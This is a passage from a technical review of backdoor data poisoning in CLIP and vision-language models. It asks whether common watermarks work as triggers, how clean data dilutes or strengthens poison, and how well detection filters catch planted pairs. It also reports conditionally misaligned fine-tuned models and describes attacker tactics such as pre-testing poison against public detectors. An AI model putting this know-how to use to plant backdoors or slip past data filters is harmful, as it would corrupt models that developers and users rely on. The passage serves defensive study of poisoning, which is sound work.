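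The evidence that triggers persist is stronger for text than for images. Wang, Yang and colleagues cite work in which simple word triggers in language models survived standard safety training. Overlays may be less persistent, since models seem to learn image triggers less firmly than word triggers.

Whether a backdoor in a poisoned CLIP model works can depend on how the developer uses the model. Carlini and Terzis tested some of their poisoned models in two ways, by matching images directly to class names and by training a new classifier on the image vectors of 50,000 clean ImageNet pictures. In some cases the backdoor worked with the first method but not the second, and they could not explain why. A developer who tested a downloaded encoder only with a new classifier could therefore miss a backdoor that still affected other uses.

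## Whether a common watermark makes a good trigger

Most of the triggers in these experiments are patterns that researchers invented, such as noise patches and faint cartoons. A watermark that is already common on the web would help an attacker because reviewers are used to seeing it and users upload images with it for their own reasons. But most images with the mark are clean, and a model that trains on them learns that the mark has little to do with the right answer.

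### How clean images dilute the association

A made-up example shows how much this dilution can vary. Suppose an attacker adds 100 poisoned pairs, all with a watermark and the same target phrase, to a fine-tuning set of 100,000 clean pairs. Suppose also that 11% of the clean images have a watermark, as in CommonPool.

| Trigger | Clean pairs with the trigger | Poisoned pairs | Share that lead to the target |
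|---|---|---|---|
| Any watermark | 11,000 | 100 | 0.9% |
| One agency's mark, present in 20 clean pairs | 20 | 100 | 83% |
| Any watermark, on a subject found in 0.5% of images | 55 | 100 | 65% |

The third row assumes that watermarks are as common on that subject as on any other, which gives 100,000 × 0.11 × 0.005 = 55 clean pairs. Combining two common features can therefore produce a rare trigger.

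To see why the share matters, imagine that the model has no clue except the trigger. If a share s of the triggered pairs lead to the target, and the model gives the target a probability p, the average penalty in training is

−s · log p − (1 − s) · log(1 − p)

This is smallest when p = s. Training would push the probability towards 0.9% in the first case, so the model would hardly ever produce the target, and towards 83% in the second, where the target would be the most likely answer.

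Real training differs from this in several ways. The clean answers are all different, so a target with a 38% share could still be more likely than any other single answer. But the model also receives the rest of the picture, and the mark has to outweigh that evidence. For example, a lighthouse in the picture is strong evidence for a caption about a lighthouse.

The number of poisoned examples matters too. An attacker with 100 poisoned pairs could fail even if they made up 83% of the examples with the mark, since the small patches in *BackdoorVLM* mostly failed with 200 pairs and no clean examples containing the patch. The main difficulty is supplying enough poisoned examples when the mark is rare and outnumbering the clean ones when it is common.

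Results from text models conflict on whether the number or the percentage of poisoned examples matters more. Those of Souly and colleagues suggest the number does, but *Phantom Transfer and the Basic Science of Data Poisoning* describes an attack that depended on the percentage. It worked as well with 2,000 poisoned and 3,000 clean examples as with 4,000 poisoned and 6,000 clean.

A well-known mark may also have an advantage that these shares don't reflect, because even a frozen image encoder probably represents a familiar name more clearly than a new pattern.

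### Common words as triggers

The most direct test of dilution uses words instead of watermarks. In *Adjustable Text-Guided Backdoor Attacks with Natural-Word Triggers on Multimodal Pretrained Models*, Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned CLIP to search for images using a picture and a description of how the result should differ from it. They wanted any description containing the word "flower" to return a picture of Hello Kitty.

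The word appeared in 116 of the 28,225 training examples. The researchers either changed the correct result for some of these examples or left them unchanged and added new ones. They counted an attack as successful if Hello Kitty was among the first ten results.

| Method | "Flower" examples that lead to Hello Kitty | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| No poisoning | 0 of 116 | 0.5% |
| Change every "flower" example | 116 of 116 (100%) | 100% |
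| Change some of them | 70 of 116 (60%) | 82.7% |
| Add altered copies of other examples | 70 of 186 (38%) | 65.3% |
| Add examples with text from ChatGPT | 70 of 186 (38%) | 4.1% |

The third and fourth rows both use 70 poisoned examples, so the drop from 82.7% to 65.3% fits the dilution argument. Dilution did not stop the attack, even though clean uses of the word outnumbered poisoned ones.

The last row has the same share and number of poisoned examples as the row above, yet the attack almost completely failed. Zhang and colleagues attribute this to the quality of the new examples. They had asked ChatGPT only for sentences of 15 to 30 words that included "flower", so the text had no connection to the pictures. The model may have linked Hello Kitty to the unusual sentences instead of to the word "flower". Something similar could happen if an attacker put a familiar watermark on images that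 were odd in some other way.

A second dataset, of clothes, is closer to the watermark case because its trigger, "red", appeared in 8.5% of the descriptions, making it nearly as common as watermarks are on web images. When the researchers added 919 altered copies to the 18,000 clean examples, the target was among the first 50 results only 33% of the time. The rate was 69% when they instead changed 919 of the 1,532 existing "red" examples.

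An outsider who publishes images can usually add examples but not remove clean ones, because those belong to other people. In the made-up example, the outsider would need about 6,700 poisoned pairs to make up 38% of the pairs with any watermark. For the mark that appears in only 20 clean pairs, 12 poisoned pairs would reach the same share, although 12 would probably be too few for the attack to work.

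Visual marks may also be weaker triggers than these words. Zhang and colleagues compared the word "flower" with two image triggers that had no clean examples to dilute them, using 116 poisoned examples for each. Hello Kitty was the top result 99% of the time with the word, 62% with a small white square, and 45% with a very faint white overlay.

### Ordinary objects and ordinary questions

Wenger, Bhattacharjee and colleagues (2022), in *Finding Naturally Occurring Physical Backdoors in Image Datasets*, looked for triggers that photographs already contain. They searched popular collections such as ImageNet for everyday objects that appear alongside the things a classifier is meant to recognise. An attacker who relabels those pictures can use them to train a backdoor into a model without taking new photographs.

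Relabelling avoids much of the dilution problem because each relabelled picture adds a poisoned example and removes a clean one, as in the second and third rows of the "flower" table. A dishonest labelling firm could do this using watermarks already in a client's images.

According to Wenger and colleagues, most defences designed for digital patterns fail against physical objects because the two kinds of trigger are too different. Abbasi and colleagues similarly warn that filtering inputs or removing patches often fails when the trigger is a natural part of the scene. A watermark is easier to deal with in one respect, because software can cover it and usually leave the subject recognisable. When the trigger is the subject itself, such as the food in a picture of food, removing it makes the image useless.

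Food is one of the triggers in Yao, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Hidden Ads*. Their backdoor adds an advertising slogan to an otherwise helpful answer, but only if the image or question involves food and the user asks for a recommendation. Both are common separately. To make the model respond only to the combination, Yao and colleagues trained it on four groups of examples:

| Food in the image or question? | Request for a recommendation? | Slogan in the answer? |
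|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Yes | No | No |
| No | Yes | No |
| No | No | No |

With 25 poisoned examples, 1% of the training set, a small vision-language model added the slogan when answering 61% of the requests that should trigger it and none of the others. The success rate rose to 86% with 100 poisoned examples and 97% with 756.

The model had learned the general idea of food rather than particular pictures. After training with the full set of poisoned examples, it performed almost perfectly on a separate collection of food photos. This makes "any watermark" more plausible as a trigger, because a model might learn what watermarks have in common despite their different words and shapes. But the rate was only 76% when the food appeared in the image and the question asked for a recommendation without mentioning food, compared with 98% when both the image and the question involved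 food.

The attacker in *Hidden Ads* controls the whole training set and publishes the finished model, so every training example with both halves of the trigger has the slogan. This is like the third row of the first table without its 55 clean pairs. In a dataset from many sources, other people's examples would include requests for food recommendations with ordinary answers.

These ordinary answers seem to be what a model needs to unlearn the association. Yao and colleagues trained the backdoored model further on 500 clean examples that did not include the full trigger. They scored the backdoor on both missed and misplaced slogans, with 1 as perfect. The score fell from 0.97 to 0.50 after one pass through the clean data, then recovered to about 0.84 as training continued. They suggest that removing the backdoor would require examples that pair the full trigger with a normal answer. Clean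 images with the attacker's watermark would serve the same purpose.

### When clean data strengthens the poison

However, *Homeopathic Learning* (Clarke, Dubiński et al., 2026) reports that poisoned examples with little effect on their own can create a backdoor once a developer mixes them with clean data that lacks the trigger.

In their main experiment, the researchers told a language model to answer only in German and had it continue lists of numbers for a user called Michael. The 5,000 resulting lists contained no German words. A copy trained on these lists alone never answered in German. When the researchers added 100,000 ordinary lists for users with other names or no name, a copy trained on both answered 72% of Michael's questions in German and always used English for everyone else. Training on the poisoned lists alone for just as long did not have this effect.

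This experiment relies on the fact that language models can pass on habits to copies of themselves through seemingly unrelated data. But Clarke and colleagues found the same pattern without relying on this effect. They trained a model to give a user named Michael outdated bird names from an 1838 book, and it sometimes answered unrelated questions like someone from the 19th century. With 600 such examples alone, this happened in 8% of answers to Michael. Adding 20,000 examples with modern bird names for other users raised the rate to 72%.

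Their explanation is that the model has to work out what caused the unusual answers. In the poisoned data, the task and the trigger always appear together, so either could be responsible, and the model attributes the behaviour mainly to the task. Clean examples of the same task show that the task alone doesn't lead to the behaviour, which leaves the trigger. Clarke and colleagues express this as a simple regression:

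L = 1 / [1 + c/n_p + c/(a + q · n_c)]

L is how strongly the trigger produces the behaviour outside the training task, from 0 to 1. There are n_p poisoned examples and n_c clean ones, and q measures how closely the clean examples resemble the poisoned ones, from 0 (unrelated) to 1 (the same task). The constants a and c set how hard it is for the model to link the behaviour to the task and to the trigger, respectively. With illustrative values of a = 50 and c = 1,500, 5,000 poisoned examples give an L of 0.03 without clean data and 0.76 with 100,000 closely matching clean examples.

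None of the clean examples in these experiments contained the trigger, which is an important difference from common watermarks. The regression can be extended to include m clean examples that do contain it:

L = s / [1 + c/(n_p + m) + c/(a + q · n_c)], where s = n_p/(n_p + m)

Here s is the share from the dilution argument. L falls from 0.76 to 0.43 if m is 5,000, and to 0.09 if m is 50,000. In this simple model, clean images that carry the same mark still weaken the attack, but other clean images help the attacker by making the trigger stand out.

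Clean images with other marks could also help the attacker. In their only image experiment, Clarke and colleagues used a small classifier of handwritten digits. They put a white patch in the bottom right corner of 500 training pictures of the digits 0 to 4 and labelled them all 7. The classifier then labelled 9.8% of patched test pictures of 5, 6, 8 and 9 as 7, although those digits had never appeared with the patch in training. The rate rose to 60.5% when the training data also included 9,000 correctly labelled pictures of 0 to 4 without the patch.

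Half of the training pictures without the trigger had an identical patch in the bottom left corner, to stop the classifier from treating every white patch as the trigger. Other agencies' watermarks could have the same effect in a web dataset. In the made-up example, 10,980 of the 11,000 clean watermarked pairs have some other mark, and these pairs might help a model learn that only one mark leads to the target.

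Clean data can help an attack only up to a point. With 100,000 clean examples, the German experiment still needed about 500 poisoned ones. More clean data also began to weaken the effect once the average training batch contained less than one poisoned example. In the made-up example, with batches of 128, only about one batch in eight would contain a poisoned pair, so extra clean data might not help the attacker.

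Apart from the digits, all of this evidence comes from text. It applies to watermarks and vision-language models only by analogy.

### Triggers that nobody chose

Mixing in clean data can also hide bad behaviour. *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) studied language models that had become generally harmful after training on one narrow kind of bad example. Adding harmless examples can reduce this problem, but the researchers found that the harmful behaviour could survive in situations resembling the bad data.

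In one experiment, researchers fine-tuned GPT-4o on recipes. The fish recipes, which made up 20% of the data, all contained a poisonous ingredient, and the rest were safe. The resulting model gave no harmful answers to the standard test questions. When the researchers changed a question about being bored on a road trip to one about a fishing trip, 8.7% of the answers were harmful.

In another experiment, 20% of the training data was insecure code and the rest was ordinary conversation. GPT-4o normally gave harmful answers less than 0.4% of the time, but 22.3% of the time when instructed to format its answer like code. Across all the questions, the rate rose with the share of insecure code, though on some questions it peaked at an intermediate share.

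The models learned fish and code formatting as triggers because these features separated the bad examples from the harmless ones, though nobody had chosen them for that purpose. A watermark could become a natural backdoor trigger in the same way if most of the bad examples in a dataset came from one website that stamped its name on every picture. This too is an analogy, since Dubiński and colleagues tested only text.

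The clean data included safe recipes for other dishes but none for fish. For images, the equivalent of the missing safe fish recipes would be safe examples with the same watermark.

### Accidental activation

An attacker normally has to add an artificial trigger to an image to activate the backdoor, but innocent users would activate it themselves by uploading images with a common watermark. Suppose people upload a million images a day to a system, with the same mix of watermarks and subjects as the made-up training set, and the backdoor always works.

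| Trigger | Accidental activations per day | Chance that a random test of 1,000 images includes the trigger |
|---|---|---|
| Any watermark | 110,000 | almost 100% |
| One agency's mark | 200 | 18% |
| Any watermark, on the chosen subject | 550 | 42% |

A backdoor that responded to any watermark would be easy to notice if it made the model refuse to answer or misidentify every car. Dilution also makes it the hardest of the three to plant. A backdoor triggered by one agency's mark could easily go undetected in a test of 1,000 images and still affect 200 uploads a day.

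The risk that a backdoor is discovered depends on its output as well as its trigger. NIST's advice that triggers must be rare assumes that frequent activation would noticeably damage the model's performance. *Hidden Ads* is designed to avoid this damage by giving the user a correct answer and a slogan that looks like part of a recommendation. This attacker wants accidental activations, because each one shows another advertisement.

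Zhang and colleagues also consider how often an attacker would want a backdoor to work. A shop's search engine that returned the same product for every query containing "T-shirt" would soon attract attention. They therefore developed a way to weaken the backdoor by slightly changing the poisoned images during training. This could reduce the "flower" attack's success rate from 100% to about 5%. The method requires access to the fine-tuning process, so an attacker who only publishes images online could not use it.

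Backdoors can also respond to inputs that resemble the trigger. In one experiment by Clarke and colleagues, the trigger was an instruction to do whatever would pass an automatic grading script. The model gave harmful answers 15.7% of the time with that instruction, and about 10% of the time with a similar one it had never seen, compared with 5% before training. The ImageNet tests by Li and colleagues suggest that a backdoor tied to one agency's watermark might also affect pictures from other agencies, which would increase both the harm and the chance of discovery.

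The backdoor would harm some users more than others. On an online marketplace, a dishonest seller could use a rival shop's logo as the trigger, and the rival would set off the backdoor with every honest upload. Anyone investigating the model's strange answers would find that all of them involved the rival's pictures.

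## Finding and removing overlaid images

If developers could remove every watermarked image before training, a model couldn't learn to associate a watermark with an answer, no matter who added the watermark. But the available software misses many watermarks and flags many clean images. Developers also can't discard every image that contains text, because they want their models to be able to read.

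### Four kinds of detector

An image classifier takes in the whole picture and outputs the probability that it has a watermark. An object detector draws a box around each suspected mark, so the developer also knows where to crop or erase. Text-recognition software finds and transcribes writing, so it can detect an agency's name but not a wordless logo. A developer can also ask a vision-language model whether the picture has a watermark.

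Lee and colleagues compared a text reader, RolmOCR, with a general-purpose vision-language model, Gemma 3. RolmOCR is also a vision-language model, specialised in transcription, so they gave both models the same question. The question's definition of a watermark included a web address, brand name or author's name in a corner.

They used a standard test set, with 3,299 watermarked images and 3,289 clean ones, and their own 955 labelled images from CommonPool. Precision is the share of flagged images that really have a watermark, and recall is the share of watermarked images that the detector flags. The F1 score combines the two:

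F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

| Detector | Kind | F1, standard test | F1, web images | Clean web images flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv8 | Object detector | 96.7 | 46.8 | 9% |
| MobileViTv2 | Image classifier | 88.5 | 19.2 | 75% |
| RolmOCR | Text reader | 66.3 | 54.8 | 7% |
| Gemma 3 | Vision-language model | 89.7 | 52.7 | 13% |

MobileViTv2 did slightly worse on the web images than a detector that flagged every picture, which would have scored 20.0. The gap between RolmOCR and Gemma 3 is too small to mean much, since only 106 of the web images had watermarks. RolmOCR missed more watermarks, finding 59% of them to Gemma 3's 74%, but Gemma 3 flagged nearly twice as many clean images.

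Lee and colleagues found that the detectors tended to mistake ordinary text for a watermark. In the standard set, the watermark is probably the only writing in many of the pictures, so a detector can do well by treating any writing as a watermark. Web images also contain shop signs, book covers and product labels.

The scores also fell because only 11% of the web images have watermarks, compared with half of the images in the standard set. When watermarks are rarer, false alarms more easily outnumber correct detections. If half of the web images had been watermarked and Gemma 3 had made errors at the same rates, its F1 score would have been about 79. By that estimate, around 26 of the 37 points it lost came from watermarks being rarer, and the other 11 came from the harder pictures.

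### LAION's watermark score

Many developers don't need to run a detector, because LAION-5B comes with an estimated watermark probability for every image. Lee and colleagues checked these estimates against the 1,308 LAION images they had labelled by hand. At the usual cutoff of 0.5, precision was 34.09% and recall was 51.13%.

Suppose a developer applies this cutoff to one million LAION images, of which 13.45% have a watermark:

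| | Flagged | Not flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Watermarked (134,500) | 68,800 | 65,700 |
| Clean (865,500) | 133,000 | 732,500 |

Deleting the flagged images would discard 15% of the clean ones and reduce the share with watermarks only from 13.5% to 8.2%.

A different cutoff would not solve the problem, because the scores of watermarked and clean images overlap too much. In a random pair of one watermarked and one clean image, the watermarked image has the higher score 74% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. A lower cutoff catches more watermarks but also discards many more clean images.

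### Filters in recent datasets and models

*MONET* removes an image if either LAION's watermark detector or a private one flags it. The private detector removed 2.70 million images, and LAION's removed about 0.66 million more. Using both catches more watermarks but also produces more false alarms. The curators accept that their cautious filtering may discard suitable images.

The two detectors removed about 3% of the images that reached them, far less than the 13.5% of LAION images that have watermarks. Earlier steps had probably removed many watermarked pictures. For example, the curators dropped 2.42 million images whose URLs contained the name of a stock-photo provider, including many from Unsplash and Pexels that had no visible mark. The pool also included Flickr photos and computer-generated pictures. The curators do not report the detectors' precision or recall, so the detectors may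 also have missed many overlaid images.

*Kandinsky 5.0* (2025), a family of image and video generators, also uses two watermark detectors, a classifier and an object detector. A separate filter removes images that have too many blocks of text or too much of their area covered by text. For video, the developers average the watermark scores of five frames, which could hide a mark that appears only briefly. If one frame scored 0.9 and the other four 0.05, the average would be 0.22.

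*Motif-Video 2B* (2026), another video generator, first uses text recognition to find channel logos and subtitles, then uses a vision-language model to check the remaining clips for watermarks. It also crops some overlays out instead of deleting the clip. It identifies these as text that stays in the same place in at least half of the sampled frames, since text in the scene, such as a street sign, usually moves as the camera does. It crops only the top and bottom fifths of the frame, so this can't remove a mark across the middle. The method also doesn't work for single photographs, which have no other frames to compare.

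The *Qwen-Image Technical Report* (2025) describes an image generator whose training data was filtered in seven increasingly strict stages. The filter for watermarks, QR codes and barcodes was introduced only at the fifth stage, when training moved to higher-resolution images, so the model may have learned from watermarked images in the earlier stages.

These filters serve purposes other than security. *MONET*'s curators want fewer images from providers that restrict their use, the Kandinsky developers want to avoid a bias towards subtitles and heavily annotated pictures, and the Qwen developers remove elements that interfere with viewing. A filter can serve these purposes well and still miss a few hundred planted images.

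The evidence that the filters improve quality is also indirect. *MONET* compares a model trained on its finished dataset with one trained on an equally large random sample of the original pool. The first model did better on all three measures, but the two datasets differed in many ways besides watermarks.

### Why developers keep images with text

A developer could delete every image that contains text to avoid having to distinguish watermarks from other writing, but the model would then have little chance to learn to read or draw text.

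Some developers add such images on purpose instead of removing them. The *Ovis-Image Technical Report* (2025) describes an image generator trained partly on posters, banners, logos, screen layouts, and software-generated images of clean text on varied backgrounds. On a test of drawing several pieces of English text in one picture, the model drew 92% of the words correctly, compared with 83% for Qwen-Image, a larger model.

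The Qwen developers made similar pictures, so their data pipeline removes some overlays and adds others. These steps are compatible because the captions of the added pictures describe the text. A planted overlay might have a caption about something else, but a filter that looks only at the image can't detect the mismatch.

### Scoring the picture without its text

One alternative is to check whether an image would still match its caption without the text. In *T-MARS*, Maini, Goyal and colleagues (2023) sorted 500 image-caption pairs from LAION by hand. In 20.7% of them, text was the only part of the image that matched the caption, as with many book covers. In another 19.1%, both the text and the rest of the image matched. A further 9.8% had a matching picture but unrelated text, such as a website's name.

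Their method has three steps:

1. A text detector finds the writing, and the software covers it with the average colour of the surrounding pixels.
2. A CLIP model scores how well the covered image matches the original caption.
3. The developer discards the half of the pairs with the lowest scores and trains on the rest.

The detector only has to find the text, not read it, which takes about a tenth of the computing power or less.

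Maini and colleagues trained CLIP models on filtered LAION data, using the same amount of computing each time. These are the results for one type of model on their largest pool, which held 64 million pairs:

| Filter | Pairs kept | Accuracy on ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| No further filtering | 100% | 26.3% |
| Keep the best ordinary CLIP scores | 50% | 25.7% |
| Remove images whose text repeats the caption | 86% | 29.1% |
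| T-MARS | 50% | 32.5% |

T-MARS does better than removing every image whose text repeats the caption, partly because it keeps images that are useful despite their text. A photo of a wine bottle labelled "vintage" can still teach a model what a wine bottle looks like.

However, the software covers the text only for scoring, and training then uses the original images, watermarks included. The Northlight agency's lighthouse photo from earlier has the caption "Lighthouse at dusk, Northlight". Covering the agency's name in the image might lower the score a little, but the lighthouse still matches the caption, so the photo would probably stay in the dataset with its watermark.

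### Erasing the overlay

A developer can also keep the picture and erase the mark permanently. Some software turns a picture with text into one without it in a single step. Other software first finds the text and then fills in only that area, a step called inpainting.

Most research on text removal covers writing that was already in the scene, such as road signs. Zdenek, Shimoda and Yamaguchi (2025), in *OTR*, argue that overlays are harder to remove. A sign usually has a plain background, but an overlay can run across a face, a hand and the wall behind them, and the software has to reconstruct all three.

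To test text removal, Zdenek and colleagues printed text on photos that had none, so they could compare each result with the original. On their harder set of 9,055 images, the most accurate method used one model to find the text, another to trace the letters and a third to fill them in. Its results differed from the originals by an average of about 1.8 brightness steps out of 255, compared with 2.3 for the best purpose-built text remover.

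A similarity score averaged over the whole image can be high even when a visible smear remains where the text was. It can also be low for a repair that looks natural but doesn't match the original. The test used solid lettering, so its results may not hold for translucent marks. Software that detects text would also miss a logo without words.

### Replacing the caption

Recaptioning replaces an image's caption without changing the image. Suppose an attacker has paired the watermarked lighthouse photo with the caption "a bowl of soup". A captioning model generates a new caption from the image, such as "a lighthouse at dusk", which breaks the planted connection between the watermark and soup.

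The new caption may also mention the mark. The Qwen developers tell their captioning model to quote any visible text in the caption and to list watermarks separately. Motif-Video's instructions for still images also require an exact transcription. One of the four captioning models behind *MONET* copied the whole heading of a textbook diagram into its caption. The lighthouse image might therefore get the caption "a lighthouse at dusk with the word 'Northlight' across the middle".

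This caption is accurate, and it could help a model learn to read text in images. But it also strengthens the association between the agency's mark and its name, even if the original caption never mentioned the agency. Misleading words on an image could also cause the captioning model to repeat the attacker's error in the new caption.

Developers can reduce the copying by filtering captions. The Kandinsky developers delete any sentence with non-English characters from their English captions, because their captioning model often misreads Russian. This filter would remove a Chinese agency's name written in Chinese characters but keep "Northlight".

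A caption may omit a small mark entirely. *Vis-Poison* (2026) describes an attack on systems that look up images to answer questions. Model-written captions for the altered images often covered the general content but left out the altered detail. Such omissions would help break the link between a planted watermark and any particular words, but they also mean that a developer can't rely on captions to find the marks.

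Recaptioning takes a lot of computing power. It used about 79% of the 175,000 GPU hours that went into *MONET*, while the filters for resolution, source and watermarks used about 14%. The Qwen developers mix original captions with new ones and combinations of the two, because web captions contain names of plants and cartoon characters that a captioning model may not know. They check that the original captions match their images, but a planted caption that passes this check stays in the data.

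### What these measures would do to a planted overlay

The effect depends on whether the planted caption is false (a dirty-label attack) or true (a clean-label attack). The entries in the middle columns are inferences from how each method works.

| Measure | Dirty-label attack | Clean-label attack | What researchers tested |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delete images with detected watermarks | Removes some pairs | Removes some pairs | Accuracy of the detectors |
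| T-MARS | Removes most pairs | Keeps most pairs | Accuracy of the trained model |
| Erase detected text | Removes some marks | Removes some marks | Quality of the repaired image |
| Replace every caption | Breaks most links | Keeps most links | Quality of captions and generated images |

None of these tests used a planted overlay. Lin and colleagues' backdoor makes a model describe whatever picture is in the corner of an image. They suggest removing trigger patterns before fine-tuning, but they did not test this.

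The closest evidence is on filters that compare an image with its caption. *Nightshade* (2023), which describes a tool artists use against image generators, reports that such a filter caught 47% of its poisoned pairs while wrongly flagging 10% of clean ones. Its poisoned images had subtle alterations, not overlays. In *ImgTrojan*, 78% of the poisoned pairs passed a CLIP filter once the captions included a true description.

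T-MARS might stop an attack that an ordinary CLIP filter would miss. If an attacker printed "soup" across a photo of a dog and captioned it "soup", the matching words could raise the CLIP score enough for the pair to survive filtering. T-MARS would cover the word before scoring, so only the dog would be compared with the caption.

Neither T-MARS nor recaptioning protects much against a clean-label attack. If every picture with the attacker's mark really shows a banana, a new caption will probably mention a banana too. *Shadowcast* (2024) describes an attack on vision-language models that uses no overlay. Its captions begin as a vision-language model's descriptions of the pictures, so replacing them might change very little.

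Deleting marked images or erasing the marks could work against both kinds of attack, but only for the marks the detector finds. Suppose an attacker has planted 300 pairs in a dataset of three million, and the developer deletes everything that Gemma 3 flags. If the planted marks are as easy to find as those in Lee and colleagues' web images, about 79 pairs remain. Carlini and Terzis found that 75 pairs could still have some effect on CLIP when the patch was always in the same corner, although the effect weakened in datasets of more than two million. The filter might therefore defeat this attacker, but not one who planted four times as many pairs.

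Erasing a mark may leave a faint smear. If most of the planted pictures have a smear in the same place, the model could learn the smear as the trigger instead of the mark. This would matter little if users' pictures still had the original mark, but a system that also erased marks from users' uploads could reproduce the smear and set off the backdoor.

A filter that misses the planted marks could make an attack more effective. In the earlier example of a backdoor triggered by any watermark, the data contained 100 poisoned pairs and 11,000 clean watermarked ones, so 0.9% of watermarked pairs led to the target. If a filter caught 74% of watermarks in both groups, this share would stay the same and only 26 poisoned pairs would remain. But an attacker can test images against a public detector before publishing them. If all 100 poisoned pairs got through while the filter removed 74% of the clean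 ones, the share would rise to 3.4%. It would reach 100% if the filter removed every clean watermarked image but none of the planted ones.

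## Finding poisoned pairs and repairing tuned models

A developer can also search for signs of poisoning other than the overlay itself. Planted examples have to teach a model the same association, so they usually have something in common, such as similar vectors or a repeated phrase. Other methods examine or repair a model after training. Researchers have tested the methods described here on patches, words and faint cartoons, but not on real watermarks.

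### Looking for isolated images

Huang and colleagues first train an ordinary CLIP model on the suspect data, including any poison. They then score every image in four steps:

1. Draw a random batch of 2,048 image–text pairs from the dataset.
2. Use the trained model to turn the image and everything in the batch into vectors.
3. Measure the distance from the image to its k-th nearest neighbour in the batch, with k normally set to 16.
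4. Make the same measurement for each of those 16 neighbours and compare.

The result is the simplified local outlier factor, or SLOF:

SLOF(q) = (1/k) · Σ d(q)/d(o), summed over the k nearest neighbours o of q

Here q is the image's vector, and d(q) is the distance from q to its k-th nearest neighbour. A score near 1 means the image's surroundings are about as crowded as its neighbours'. A much higher score means the image is isolated.

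With k = 3, a poisoned image might be 0.9 away from its third-nearest neighbour, while its three nearest neighbours are 0.3, 0.45 and 0.3 away from their own third-nearest neighbours. The ratios are 3, 2 and 3, which average to a SLOF of about 2.7. An ordinary image might have a distance of 0.4 and neighbours with distances of 0.4, 0.5 and 0.32. Its ratios are 1, 0.8 and 1.25, so its SLOF is about 1.

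Poisoned images score highly because they are rare. At a poisoning rate of 0.01%, the other 2,047 pairs in a poisoned image's batch have an 81% chance of all being clean. The poisoned image's nearest neighbours are then clean images, which are much closer to one another than to it.

A variant called dimensionality-aware outlier detection (DAO) raises each ratio to a power that depends on how quickly the number of points around the neighbour grows with distance. With a power of 2, the ratios in the example become 9, 4 and 9, and the score rises to 7.3. The two methods gave almost identical results in most tests.

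Huang and colleagues report the AUC, which is the chance that a random poisoned image scores higher than a random clean one. They tested two kinds of image encoder, the older ResNet-50 and a vision transformer (ViT). They also removed the 10% of pairs with the highest DAO scores and trained a new ResNet-50 model on the rest.

| Trigger | AUC, ResNet-50 | AUC, ViT | Attack success before filtering | Attack success after filtering |
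|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patch | 99.9% | 96.4% | 100% | 0.0% |
| Patch, clean-label | 97.1% | 71.5% | 95.0% | 0.0% |
| Faint cartoon | 99.9% | 88.4% | 75.9% | 0.6% |
| Photo filter | 99.6% | 97.7% | 78.7% | 9.6% |
| Three triggers with different targets | 98.7% | 86.2% | 74.7% | 15.0% |

With ResNet-50, the AUC was above 99% for eight of the ten attacks in the study. Filtering cut the success rate to below 1% for seven of the nine attacks in the retraining test. The ViT results are weaker, especially for the clean-label attack. One likely reason is that clean-label images actually show the target, so a stamped picture of a banana has other banana pictures near it. A developer can still use a ResNet-50 to detect the poison and then train a ViT on the cleaned data.

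The 15-minute scan uses about one A100 GPU hour. Training the first model takes about 100 GPU hours, and training another on the cleaned data takes about 100 more.

Even when the AUC is high, most of the flagged images can be clean. Many of CC3M's links had expired, which left 2.3 million pairs, of which about 230 were poisoned in the patch test. A cut-off that caught 95% of these also flagged 0.25% of the clean pairs, or about 5,750, so fewer than 4% of the flagged pairs were poisoned. That rate is acceptable for cleaning a dataset, but it makes a high score poor evidence that a particular website is malicious.

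### Would a common watermark stand out?

Clean images with the same common watermark could make a poisoned image look less isolated. Huang and colleagues did not test this, but they did increase the poisoning rate for the patch. With k at 16, SLOF's AUC stayed above 99% up to a rate of 5%, then fell to 63% at 10%. Increasing k to 256 brought it back to almost 100%.

At a 10% poisoning rate, a batch of 2,048 has about 205 poisoned images, so all 16 of a poisoned image's nearest neighbours can be poisoned too, and the image no longer looks isolated. With k at 256, the nearest neighbours have to include ordinary images. But SLOF still worked at 5%, when a batch had about 100 poisoned images, so it can tolerate a fair amount of crowding among them.

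Poisoned images marked with a real watermark should stand out about as well as those marked with an invented patch, though this is an inference. In the hypothetical dataset from the dilution argument, one agency's mark appeared on 20 clean images and 100 poisoned ones out of about 100,000. An average batch would contain two poisoned images and fewer than one clean image with the mark.

A backdoor triggered by any watermark would be harder to find. If 11% of clean images have a watermark, a batch contains about 225 of them, slightly more than the number of poisoned images at which SLOF failed at its usual setting. But these clean images have different subjects and captions, so CLIP may not place them close together. The backdoor probably works better the more the watermark moves an image's vector. That movement should also bring watermarked clean images closer to the poisoned ones, which would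 partly hide the poison.

Khaddaj, Leclerc and colleagues (2023), in *Rethinking Backdoor Attacks*, argue that without assumptions about the data, nobody can distinguish a trigger from a naturally occurring feature. For example, ImageNet's watermarked carton pictures would be exactly the same files if an attacker had uploaded them on purpose, so any program that examined only the files would have to give the same answer in either case.

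Every detector therefore depends on an assumption about how poison differs from ordinary data. Khaddaj and colleagues assume that the trigger is the strongest feature in the training set, while Huang and colleagues assume that poisoned images are rare and isolated. A common watermark might not meet either condition. The birthday cakes in CC3M were isolated and rare enough for Huang and colleagues' detector to find them, although there was no sign that anyone had planted them. A developer who only wants a reliable model may be happy to remove both planted and accidental associations.

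### Why similarity filters miss some poison

A filter that compares images with their captions judges each pair separately, so it can miss poisoned pairs that look normal on their own. In *TraceGuard*, Li, Xiao and colleagues (2026) tested this kind of filter on 19 attacks. It caught 97% of the poison when the attacker put a patch on ordinary pictures and gave them false captions. It caught none of the poison from Shadowcast, whose captions plausibly describe the pictures. It caught only 7% of the poison from TrojVLM, which inserts a fixed phrase into otherwise correct captions, probably because a few extra words hardly change how well a caption matches its image.

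Li and colleagues argue that poisoned examples have to influence the model as a group, so a detector should look for patterns across the dataset. Their method, TraceGuard, uses a standard CLIP model and doesn't require training on the suspect data first. One of its six measurements takes the ten images most similar to image i and compares their captions with i's caption:

support(i) = (1/10) · Σ similarity(caption i, caption j), summed over the ten nearest images j

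If the Northlight lighthouse photo has the caption "a bowl of soup", the ten nearest images will mostly show lighthouses and have lighthouse captions, so the support will be low. A second measurement starts with similar captions and compares their images. The others measure how often a phrase recurs in the dataset, whether deleting a phrase makes a caption fit its neighbours better, and two further kinds of mismatch between an example's image neighbours and its text neighbours.

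TraceGuard combines these measurements into five rankings and counts how many of them place each example in the top 10%. It then chooses the share of the data, p, that makes this score as large as possible:

p × (c − 2)

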